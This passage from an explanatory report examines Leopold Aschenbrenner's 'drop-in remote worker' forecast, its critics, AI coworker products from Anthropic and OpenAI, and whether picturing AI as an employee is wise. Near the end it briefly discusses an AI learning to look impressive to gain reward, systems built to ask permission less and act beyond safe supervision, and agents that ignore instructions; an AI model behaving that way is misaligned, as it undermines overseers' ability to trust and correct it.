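| **Half a working day** | 24,000 | Tens of thousands |
| **One week** | 240,000 | Hundreds of thousands |
| **Three weeks (the budget)** | 720,000 | Hundreds of thousands |
| **Three months** | 3.1 million | Millions: "multiple months" |

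A million tokens represents just over four weeks of work, so "multiple months" of work takes several million. This is about four orders of magnitude more than the few hundred tokens that Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 could use coherently.

Aschenbrenner suggested that four orders of magnitude of extra thinking might be worth about three orders of magnitude of extra training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He based this on a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which a small model given more time to think played as well as a much larger one. Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, and he said only that the gain would follow if language models behaved similarly.

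Treating tokens as working time involves several assumptions, including that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. That rate is a rough guess, but this hardly matters in an argument about factors of ten. If people think three times as fast, three months of work takes nine million tokens instead of three million.

A more important assumption is that the time a person spends on a task is time spent thinking. The analyst needs three weeks for the budget partly because department heads take days to reply. An AI that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 720,000 tokens in two hours, but it would then have to wait for the same replies. Some of what a person learns in a month also comes from seeing what happens, such as whether the large May shipment really did show up in June's costs, and an AI could not discover that by thinking harder.

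The comparison also assumes that later tokens are as useful as earlier ones. Suppose the budget takes 200 steps, each relying on the ones before, and the AI gets each step right 99% of the time. It has about a 13% chance of finishing without a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine in ten mistakes, its chance of finishing with none uncorrected rises to about 82%. The AI therefore needs to be able to check its work as well as keep working.

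Aschenbrenner recognised this problem, writing that models could read long texts but went off track or got stuck when producing them. He hoped that a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts, would teach models to plan and correct their errors. In a footnote he added that this would require a new kind of training, because the internet contains very few records of everything a person thought while working on a project for a month.

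### From one new hire to 100 million researchers

In the essay, Aschenbrenner uses the remote worker to give AGI a concrete meaning. He complained that people had started to use "AGI" for a very good chatbot. By the term, he meant a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including that of an AI researcher or engineer.

Copies of this system are also the workforce in his larger argument about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. He described an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of ideas, testing them with experiments and interpreting the results, all of which can be done at a computer. A company would have to train and onboard only one automated researcher and could then copy it.

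Aschenbrenner estimated how many copies of an AI researcher could run at once. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough at 2024 prices to generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of roughly 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left the equivalent of 100 million researchers. He thought they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year or less, and he called this an intelligence explosion.

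This estimate also treats tokens as working time, so it has the same problems. If an AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result, the 100 million researchers would do the work of ten million. That is still far more than the few hundred people he thought were doing this work at a leading lab, so the error would not refute his argument. The more serious problem is that all the copies would need chips for their experiments.

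Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck. He credited his friend James Bradbury with the best version of the objection. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but they contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack computing power. If so, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the labs' unpublished methods. He also thought automated researchers would choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes, and so could get at least ten times as much from the same chips. That is plausible, since he reported colleagues at AI labs saying that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. But he was estimating how good automated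 researchers would be before any existed.

He also expected the last 10% of the job to be hard to automate, so he gave a slower schedule. In it, AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, three times or more the following year, and ten times in 2028 or 2029, leading to superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI by 2027 would be able to do basically all cognitive jobs, but his larger argument requires AI to do only one remote job, AI research. An AI that was very good at machine learning experiments but couldn't manage the hospital-bed company's budget could still set off the intelligence explosion he described. An AI company could therefore automate most of its research without having a product that other firms could hire.

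### Does more computing power make an employable worker?

In 2024, a lot of evidence linked effective compute to test scores. Models had improved predictably with scale for years, and sceptics had repeatedly underestimated them. In August 2021, for instance, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students. The best models scored 50%, well above the top of the forecasters' range.

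The connection between test scores and jobs is weaker. A company that hires a high school student also gets someone who can remember yesterday's instructions and notice when a task is going wrong. Exams don't measure these abilities because almost all students have them, but for AI models they have to be measured separately. The school comparison is misleading here because it puts a model and a person at the same level based on tests designed for people.

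Aschenbrenner answered that unhobbling would supply the missing abilities. He even thought that a drop-in remote worker might not need an underlying model much better than GPT-4. If he was right, the arrival date depends mainly on how long unhobbling takes, rather than on the 100,000-fold growth in effective compute. He called unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about this weakness. Patel understood why models were good at answering questions, since developers had trained them on Wikipedia and similar text. He wondered where the equivalent data would come from for understanding a Zoom call or working out from a Slack conversation what a project was about. Aschenbrenner answered that a model with a good enough education could learn by itself, as a college student can. When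 Patel asked how long this would take to work out, Aschenbrenner said between six months and three years. The upper end of that range is June 2027. Unlike his estimates of computing power, this estimate is not based on a trend line.

Aschenbrenner gave a slightly later date in the interview than in the essay, telling Patel that the models would resemble a drop-in remote worker by 2027 or 2028. His best guess was that "true AGI" would require a training cluster using about ten gigawatts, which he expected in 2028 or perhaps a little sooner.

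The supply of text was another uncertainty. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner cited an estimate that a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion without duplicates. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its data, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as Llama 3 would need about ten times as much data, or 150 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, but research he cited found that repeating it stops helping after about 16 passes. He saw a "very real chance" of progress stalling, though he expected the labs to find a way round the problem.

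He also acknowledged that unhobbling might not go far enough, which would leave companies with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He therefore makes a good case that models would become much more intelligent by the end of 2027, but a weaker one that companies could hire them.

### Early objections

Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith. He thought the obstacles could be overcome, but that this would take new methods and more time. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

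Kannegieter's most fundamental objection was that language models could not reason. They did well on questions similar to their training data and failed on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 got less than 10% of calculations right when the numbers had five or more digits. In July 2024, the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract visual puzzles where people averaged 84%. He thought showing a model how to break a problem into steps would not help, because the model would still have to choose the right steps.

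He also objected that models make things up. A self-driving car that was right 90% of the time would be useless, and an AI researcher that built on its own false results would soon be useless too. The 200-step budget supports the same conclusion. A good reply would have to show that an AI can catch nearly all of its mistakes, even if it still makes them.

Kannegieter also objects that much of what experts know isn't written down, and that they might be unable to write some of it down. This applies directly to office work. No document mentions the hospital-bed company's late freight invoices, for example, so a longer context would not reveal them, and the AI would have to know to ask.

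A commenter on an internet forum focused on the gap between chatbots and agents, which had so far seemed stubbornly large. In the commenter's experience, longer contexts had helped less than expected because models couldn't keep track of what they were doing. Aschenbrenner's plan was to have models produce far more tokens while staying on track, but the commenter thought "staying on track" just restated the original problem. The criticism was fair, because the essay offered little beyond the hope that some reinforcement learning would be enough.

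A partial reply came in December 2024. After OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3, the commenter added a note conceding that more computation at test time did seem to produce reasoning, and that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say.

### What happened to longer thinking and computer use

OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, within four months of the essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025, and longer thinking has since become standard in leading models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts on a personal blog, counts this forecast among his clearest successes because he had described a kind of product that did not yet exist.

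The same review also covers Aschenbrenner's forecast for GPQA, a test of science questions that are hard even for people with PhDs. The best model in June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored about 60%, while experts scored about 80% in their own fields. Aschenbrenner expected models to master the test within a generation or two. OpenAI's GPT-5 later scored 88.4% without tools, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.3% with extended reasoning. Kannegieter's claim that language models can't reason therefore turned out to be a poor reason to doubt that they could answer expert questions.

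Aschenbrenner may have had an advantage because he had recently worked at one of the companies developing these models, though he said the essay relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* allows for this and still credits him with foresight, arguing that even the labs had not yet agreed on longer thinking when he published. Inside knowledge wouldn't make the forecast less correct, but it would make it weaker evidence that drawing straight lines on a graph is a good way to predict when AI will be able to do a job.

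According to the same review, recent gains have come mainly from reinforcement learning after the main training run, not from making that run larger. In Aschenbrenner's terms, much of the improvement came from unhobbling, which fits that half of his argument better than the other. Kannegieter had warned that this kind of training would be hard to apply to most tasks because, unlike a game of Go, they have no clear winner. That still matters for the choice of jobs, because a computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, while the finance director may not know for a year whether a budget was any good.

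In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its Claude model look at a screen, move the cursor and type. Aschenbrenner had expected this general-purpose approach, but agents have made their largest gains in programming, where they can work directly with files and commands without having to find the right button.

Aschenbrenner's letter to investors of 24 November 2026 includes two figures for Anthropic, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). AI agents there work about 19 hours for every hour worked by a human researcher, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024.

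These figures show that agents now do a great deal of computer work at one of the companies that build them, but not that each researcher has 19 colleagues. An hour of an agent's time, like a month's worth of tokens, may include attempts that a person would not have needed to make. The amount of code is also a poor measure of how much engineers achieve, because a good solution can be shorter than a bad one. The source isn't neutral, as Anthropic is the largest private holding of Aschenbrenner's fund.

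There is less evidence that AI can do the other things he meant by using a computer as a person does, such as joining a video call, following the discussion and emailing the right person afterwards. The financial analyst does more of this than the programmer.

### The 2027 date at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner has not moved his forecast to a later date. In his investor letter, he predicts superintelligence in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Under the letter's schedule for 2027, reported in 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June and 95% by November, and an automated AI researcher better than any human would follow by the end of the year.

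The 2024 essay gave two schedules, and this is close to the faster one, which had AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. His best guess at the time was that the last few tasks would be hard to automate and would delay superintelligence to the end of the decade. He has therefore become more confident in the faster schedule.

His reasoning has changed less than his confidence. According to 凤凰网, he estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, the same rate as in 2024, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of about three. He now adds that AI agents have begun to speed up progress in algorithms. 虎嗅网 reports that he therefore expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, although the supply of chips and the need for human judgement still limit how many experiments the labs can run. He also admits that the curve behind his forecast for Claude is a hypothesis,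 not a line fitted to data. This matters because the essay's appeal in 2024 was that it seemed to need only fitted lines.

The letter's milestones concern AI research, so they could all be met without anyone building an AI that could take over the hospital-bed company's budget. Aschenbrenner still expects AI to do most office work, but he now describes it differently. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, quotes him telling *The New Yorker* that "agent swarms", hundreds of AI agents working together under a few people, will soon do most white-collar work. As an example, he said two employees at his own firm do as much work as roughly 60 software engineers would.

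The drop-in remote worker he described in 2024 was a colleague who joined a team and took on projects, whereas the two employees at his firm direct a large number of agents. If they really do replace 58 engineers, the economic effect may be as large as he predicted. But the firm has reorganised its work around the agents, and the drop-in worker was supposed to make that reorganisation unnecessary.

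The wider economy shows little sign of either arrangement. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and Lutz reports that growth for the year was on track for about 3%, while Aschenbrenner has predicted 10% or more. Workers who use AI on the job said in August that it saved them about 2% of their time, which is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, or between three and four hours a month. In 2024 Aschenbrenner told Patel that AI progress would have to be "pretty lame" not to save the average office worker a few hours a month. AI has met that low standard for the people who use it, but it is still far from being able to replace them.

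None of this refutes the forecast, which runs to the end of 2027. The essay expected most of the economic gains to arrive suddenly once AI became easy to adopt, so slow growth before then is consistent with it. Growth would also be slow if the forecast were wrong, so the figures are poor evidence either way until the deadline is closer.

Reviewers generally think that Aschenbrenner's technology forecasts have done well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that by May 2026 most of those it examined had come true, had gained support or were on track, while most of his political predictions had not. The *New Yorker* profile, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), lists several of his predictions for 2027, including that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, and says that all of them have already come true.

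That prediction is about intelligence, so an expert chatbot could fulfil it. The success of his investments doesn't settle the matter either. His fund returned more than 1,000% between late 2024 and mid-2026, mostly from companies that supply AI infrastructure, then lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026. The gains suggest that he was right about how much companies would spend on chips and power, which was the better-supported half of his argument from the start.

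Other forecasters disagree about the date by more than a decade. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* compares his 2027 date with those on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) hosted in November, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while his opponent, Ege Erdil, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. They were closer on whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Kokotajlo thought more likely than not and Erdil put at about 20%.

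## How AI companies and the press took up the AI colleague

When Aschenbrenner described the drop-in remote worker in June 2024, no company sold anything like it. Twenty months later, OpenAI was inviting businesses to "hire AI coworkers". In between, executives, journalists and forecasters applied the idea of an AI colleague to everything from office software to a superhuman scientist. They often left out the requirements that the AI learn a job and fit into a firm, which make Aschenbrenner's description hard to meet.

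### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with all the interfaces available to "a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

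Like the drop-in remote worker, Amodei's powerful AI uses a computer and works independently, but it has to be far more intelligent. An AI that did the hospital-bed company's budget as well as an average analyst would be a drop-in worker but fall far short of powerful AI. Amodei also didn't require the AI to learn a particular firm's habits, so a brilliant system that needed a new briefing for every task might meet his definition but be frustrating to work with as an analyst.

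Amodei expected developers to run millions of copies of a model at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he called the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At ten times human speed, the analyst's three weeks of work on the budget (120 working hours) would take 12 hours, provided the department heads answered immediately.

Amodei recognised that extra intelligence may add little when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from training more pilots. He suggested asking how much intelligence helps when the limit is data, time for an experiment, or people's willingness to change their habits. He expected intelligent systems to find ways around many of these limits eventually. At first, though, his AI employee would think much faster than it finished projects.

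### Collaborators and a workforce in January 2025

Three executives publicly described AI agents as workers in January 2025. Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He had described AGI as a remote coworker in 2022, and now he gave a year for something similar. But he put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, and in the next sentence he wrote about putting "great tools in the hands of people". Readers could therefore take his forecast as a bold one about AI workers or a modest one about tools.

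Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. He told the CES technology show that AI agents were "the new digital workforce" and would become a multitrillion-dollar industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia sells the chips that such a workforce would run on. The same article described OpenAI's first agent feature, Tasks, which had just come out and let ChatGPT users schedule reminders and news summaries.

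Amodei introduced the "virtual collaborator" at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes him describing it as "an assistant in your workplace that you use personally". It would write and test code, talk to coworkers, draft documents, send emails and Slack messages, and check in with its user occasionally. At a dinner there, according to TIME, he said virtual collaborators would operate "a lot like a co-worker".

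An assistant that belongs to one person is a more modest product than Aschenbrenner's new hire, which has a job of its own. But in the same appearance, Amodei also said he was relatively confident that AI models would gradually become better than people at almost everything within two or three years. People would then have to discuss, he said, how to organise the economy and where to find meaning.

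Amodei suspected, but did not promise, that a very strong version of the collaborator would arrive in 2025, perhaps in the first half. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, calling them "a large step toward the virtual collaborator". One customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, had Opus 4 work by itself for seven hours to reorganise a software project. The model could also keep notes in files, and it wrote itself a navigation guide while playing a Pokémon game. Both abilities are useful in a colleague, but seven hours is far short of the weeks of independent work that Aschenbrenner had described, and most of Anthropic's evidence came from programming.

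Altman's forecast is harder to check because he didn't say how much a company's output had to change. The writer Cal Newport treated it as a failure in the title of a later post, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* A reader replied that coding agents had come first because programming is more structured than booking flights or negotiating house prices. The reader also thought coding agents were easier to sell because executives who buy them can lay people off. These are one commenter's guesses, but the point about structure fits how much better agents have done at programming than at other office work.

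### A definition for the US government

The employee comparison appeared in a policy document in March 2025, when Anthropic (2025) answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan with a version of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Such AI would be able to use every interface available to "a human doing digital work today" and would work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, "much like a highly capable employee would". Anthropic's safety policy already used a junior remote researcher as a threshold.

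Anthropic became more confident about timing each time it restated the definition. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that it could arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic then published a summary on its website that cited the essay but dropped the hedge, stating "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Someone who read only the summary would think Amodei had made a firmer forecast than he did.

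Anthropic's submission also included a much more ordinary proposal to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to their work. This would give every government worker an "AI-powered assistant". The document therefore asked officials to prepare for AI that works like a highly capable employee and, in the meantime, to buy AI that helps their current employees.

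### What onboarding means in three products

Anthropic and OpenAI both released products in the first half of 2026 that they compared to coworkers. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January and Claude Tag on 23 June, and OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February. Only OpenAI's announcement used the word "onboarding", but each product needs some equivalent.

| | Claude Cowork | OpenAI Frontier | Claude Tag |
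|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's description** | Like "leaving messages for a coworker" | "AI coworkers" | Joins Slack "as a team member" |
| **Who assigns the work** | One user | Teams across a company | Anyone in the Slack channel |
| **What the customer sets up** | Access to a folder, standing instructions | Links to company databases and software, an identity and permissions for each agent | Access to channels and tools, a spending limit |
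| **How the AI learns about the firm** | It reads the user's files and instructions | It draws on the linked systems, stored memories and feedback | It reads the channel and remembers what seems relevant |

**Claude Cowork.** Anthropic built Cowork after noticing that programmers were also using its coding agent for almost everything besides coding. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes how users start by choosing a folder where Claude can read, edit and create files. Claude then makes a plan, carries it out and reports its progress. In February Anthropic added standing instructions, in which users describe their role and preferred tone and format.

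At the hospital-bed company, the finance director would put the ledger in the folder and write an instruction about late freight invoices, as in the middle column of the earlier table.

Anthropic presents Cowork as something users need to supervise. They may leave it messages as they would for a coworker, but they remain responsible for what it does in response. Claude asks before taking significant actions, and Anthropic warns that Claude may misunderstand instructions and can delete files if told to. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) connects this caution to complaints about "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that people lose time correcting it.

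**OpenAI Frontier.** OpenAI (2026) starts from how firms take on employees and argues that AI coworkers also need onboarding, institutional knowledge, feedback and access to the right systems. Much of this onboarding is engineering work. The customer connects its databases, customer records and internal applications so that every agent can draw on the same information, and the agents then build up memories as they work.

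OpenAI also used the drop-in claim as a selling point. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) quotes Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, telling reporters that businesses lacked a simple way to use agents as teammates "without the need to rework everything". Yet OpenAI also sends its own engineers to work beside the customer's staff and help them build and run the agents, which is support that few human hires come with.

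OpenAI could reply that the customer does most of this work only once. Suppose it costs the hospital-bed company $300,000 to connect its systems. That is too much for one AI analyst when the average office employee there earns $95,000 a year, but it comes to $10,000 each for 30 AI workers. Frontier might then be easy to extend after a difficult setup, which is a weaker promise than a worker who needs no reorganisation, but still a valuable one.

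The most detailed example in OpenAI's announcement also covers less than a whole job. Engineers at one company had been spending nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests failed. Frontier's AI coworkers now gather the logs, documents and code for each failure and identify the most likely cause, which has cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. The saving is impressive, but it comes from one task that the company repeats very often, while a remote analyst has many different tasks, some of which nobody has defined in advance.

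**Claude Tag.** Of the three, the product described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) is the most like a new colleague. Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude and can ask it to do things by typing its name. Administrators decide which channels and tools it may use, and its memories stay within those limits, so the Claude that works with the sales team cannot pass what it learns to engineers. If a customer turns on "ambient" behaviour, Claude also raises things nobody asked about and follows up on tasks that have gone quiet. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told Fortune (2026) that those two tools were "very single-player", while Claude Tag was multiplayer.

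Onboarding here means that Claude reads the conversations in the channel. Anthropic claims that this gives Claude the "tacit knowledge" it needs, but the term usually refers to things that people know without writing them down. If the bookkeeper once complained in the channel that freight invoices arrive a month late, Claude can use that when it explains April's costs, but it would still have to ask if everybody in the office knew about the delay and no one had written it down.

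*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) gives examples from inside the company, including weekly reports on product issues and legal reviews. Anthropic's most striking claim is about code. In its announcement, Anthropic credits its internal version of Claude Tag with creating 65% of the product team's code, while Fortune reports Wu as saying that it approves and incorporates 65% of the code changes the team submits. Anthropic's wording is the safer of the two. Fortune's version would give the AI more authority, because approval is usually the point at which a second programmer looks for the first one's mistakes.

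### An assistant, an employee or a replacement

Words such as "collaborator" and "coworker" cover three arrangements that would be very different for the analyst at the hospital-bed company. If the AI is an assistant, she still builds the budget and is responsible for it, but finishes sooner. If it is an employee, the finance director assigns it the budget and supervises its work, and the analyst does something else. If it is a replacement, she loses her job.

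Anthropic has mostly promised an assistant. Amodei described the virtual collaborator as an assistant, and Cowork works for a single user who stays in charge. Claude Tag is closer to an employee, since it belongs to the team and can act without being asked. OpenAI promised an employee in Frontier, which has "human managers" and gives every agent its own identity. But an executive at the insurer State Farm, one of the first companies to adopt Frontier, said in OpenAI's announcement that it would help give State Farm's staff "better tools to serve our customers".

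In the three product announcements, the companies don't promise that AI will replace workers, but they discuss that possibility elsewhere, as Amodei did at Davos. OpenAI's workforce plan, *AI at Work* (2025), predicts that AI will create some jobs and change others, and that "some jobs will disappear". Employers with access to AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, would also have an obvious reason to replace people.

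"Coworker" is a convenient word for a company in this position. It suggests to a buyer that the AI can do a share of the work, and to the buyer's staff that they will keep their jobs. The staff matter to the sale because they have to explain the ledger to the AI and correct its early mistakes, and they may be reluctant to help if they think they are training their replacement.

The arrangements are also harder to distinguish than they look. Suppose the company had four analysts and an AI assistant saved each of them a quarter of their time. Three could now do the work of four. The company might use the extra time to do more analysis, or it might not hire anyone when one of the analysts left. In the second case a job has disappeared, although the company never bought an AI to replace the analyst and no single AI took over her work.

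Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI. The Decoder described the goal of OpenAI's Frontier as integrated "AI employees", also in quotation marks. "Employee" is probably the more accurate word for what OpenAI described, because a coworker is an equal and Frontier's agents have managers. But "employee" also makes the product sound further along than the hardware-testing example does.

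### From podcasts and forums to *The New York Times*

Aschenbrenner's essay reached people who already followed AI in the summer of 2024, partly through his long interview with Patel and partly through internet forums. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a more dramatic forecast, spread the same way the following spring. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging. Both discussed it on Patel's podcast. A user reposted half the story on a forum, where another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against the scenario's early dates.

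*AI 2027* presents the assistant, the employee and the replacement as successive stages. In mid 2025, companies advertise agents as a "personal assistant" that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. Coding agents, meanwhile, start to "function more like employees", taking instructions through Slack or Microsoft's Teams and making large changes by themselves. By early 2026, OpenBrain has a model that resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It knows more facts than any person but does badly at simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing an unfamiliar video game. Managers work around this weakness by dividing a day's work into smaller pieces.

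In *AI 2027*, AI starts replacing workers in late 2026, when junior software engineers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs prosper. OpenBrain then pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks, so that its next model can learn from the recordings. Patel had asked Aschenbrenner where the training data for office work would come from, and this is one answer. During 2027 the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

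AI 2027 described its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and said progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in its story. Its prediction of coding agents in Slack was correct, which is unsurprising because companies were already building them.

The comparison of AI to a remote worker reached a general audience on 15 May 2025, when Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. A transcript appeared as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Kokotajlo explained that AI companies were training their systems to work as agents. "Basically, you can think of it as a remote worker," he said, except that it is an AI. He described giving it a task, after which it browses the web, writes and runs some code, edits some documents and comes back when it has finished.

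Kokotajlo's remote worker comes back after half an hour, or even ten minutes, while Aschenbrenner's takes weeks and has spent its first few weeks learning the job. Kokotajlo wasn't trying to define AGI, and his comparison was a good way to explain agents to listeners who had only used a chatbot. But it shows how much the meaning of the phrase had widened. In 2026, someone who heard the interview could reasonably conclude that remote AI workers had arrived, and a reader of *Situational Awareness* could reasonably deny it.

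Kokotajlo expected AI to move quickly from short tasks to whole jobs. In his scenario AI could automate software engineering by early 2027, although by the time of the interview he thought 2028 more likely. He and Douthat agreed that in the scenario most other jobs would be safe for about 18 months. Kokotajlo argued that people could not move into new kinds of work as they had after earlier waves of automation, because AGI could do the new jobs too.

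Douthat was sceptical about physical work, which an AI remote worker would need a body to do. A superintelligence might design a robot plumber, but somebody would still need land for the factory and a supply of parts, and he guessed that this would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo thought it would go substantially faster, because governments afraid of falling behind China would remove the obstacles.

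### Is it wise to picture AI as a worker?

The comparison may influence what developers build as well as how people understand it. Cowork asks permission before taking a significant action. This is a sensible precaution in an assistant, but a manager would expect a new employee to ask less often by the second month. Developers trying to build an employee therefore have a reason to treat each request for permission as a defect and remove it. The resulting systems could act more independently than anyone can safely supervise.

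Firms let employees work independently partly because employees have something to lose. An analyst who hides a mistake risks her job and reputation, and she can only do damage at one company at a time. An AI has no career to protect, and thousands of firms may be using copies of the same model, with the same flaws. Because an AI resembles an employee, a manager could trust it like one even though these safeguards are missing.

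It is hard to tell whether the comparison has had this effect. In January 2026 Anthropic offered an agent that works for one user, and in June it offered one that can watch a channel and schedule its own tasks. This fits the objection, but Anthropic might have done the same if everyone had called these products software, because customers save more time when they have less to approve, and better models need less correction.

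The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised a related worry about wages in *The Turing Trap*. He argued that AI designed to imitate people tends to replace them and weaken their bargaining power, while AI that does things people cannot do leaves them with something to contribute.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which would do a defined task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some would help develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything people wanted done, including AI research. No single system would need broad goals of its own or a permanent place in an organisation. Developers could still build such an agent, but they wouldn't need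 one to get the benefits of advanced AI.

For the hospital-bed company, one service would compare the ledger with the shipping records, a second would forecast costs and a third would draft the budget. The analyst would decide what to ask each of them and check the results. These services are easier to supervise than a single AI with access to everything, because each can do only limited harm. But somebody has to know which services to use. If nobody suspects the freight invoices, the comparison that would reveal the problem won't be requested, whereas a good employee might notice it while doing something else.

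OpenAI's example of the failed hardware tests fits Drexler's picture rather well. The AI has a clear task and finishes it in minutes. OpenAI calls the AI a coworker, but it could equally accurately be called a service for diagnosing failures.

The best defence of the worker comparison is that people underrate AI without it. Aschenbrenner complained that many people imagined AGI as a very good chatbot. Biologists told Amodei that AI could analyse data but couldn't produce more of it or improve it. He asked them to imagine a "virtual biologist" instead, who chooses experiments and tells laboratory robots or human colleagues how to run them, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Someone who thinks of AI only as a tool for analysing data would be badly prepared for this possibility.

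The comparison can also make people more careful. Kokotajlo used it to explain to Douthat why an AI might pursue goals its developers hadn't intended. A call centre worker appears to want to solve your problem, but may care more about protecting themselves if the company pays or punishes workers based on something else. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for impressive research might learn to look impressive. Firms have also long limited what new employees can see and change, and OpenAI and Anthropic both borrowed from that practice when they gave their agents separate identities and permissions.

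These arguments support thinking of AI as a worker when planning for what it might do, but they give weaker support for trying to make it resemble one. Schneier's *AI & Humans* reports mixed results from organisations that put agents into human teams. Managers may find that the agents ignore instructions, or spend a long time on tasks that simpler software could have done. Yet the people who get the most out of the technology find that it behaves remarkably like a human, especially when groups of agents have to cooperate. Managers can therefore be misled by expecting agents to behave like people or by expecting them to behave like ordinary software.

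In August 2026, Brockman remarked that people at OpenAI dislike requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT. In a passage Willison quotes, he concluded that people care about their relationships and about helping each other, and that they want AI to give them time back or improve the time they spend together, rather than become "a layer separating people". OpenAI had started selling AI coworkers six months earlier, but this sounds more like an argument for assistants. An assistant, or a set of services like Drexler's, would let the analyst ask the department heads for their estimates herself. They would probably answer her sooner than they would answer an AI coworker, but the company would still be paying an analyst.

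## A safety threshold written as a remote researcher

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Certain precautions depended on this threshold, so Anthropic had to decide whether its AI could do somebody's whole job, which a company doesn't have to do just to call its product a coworker.

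### What the threshold was for

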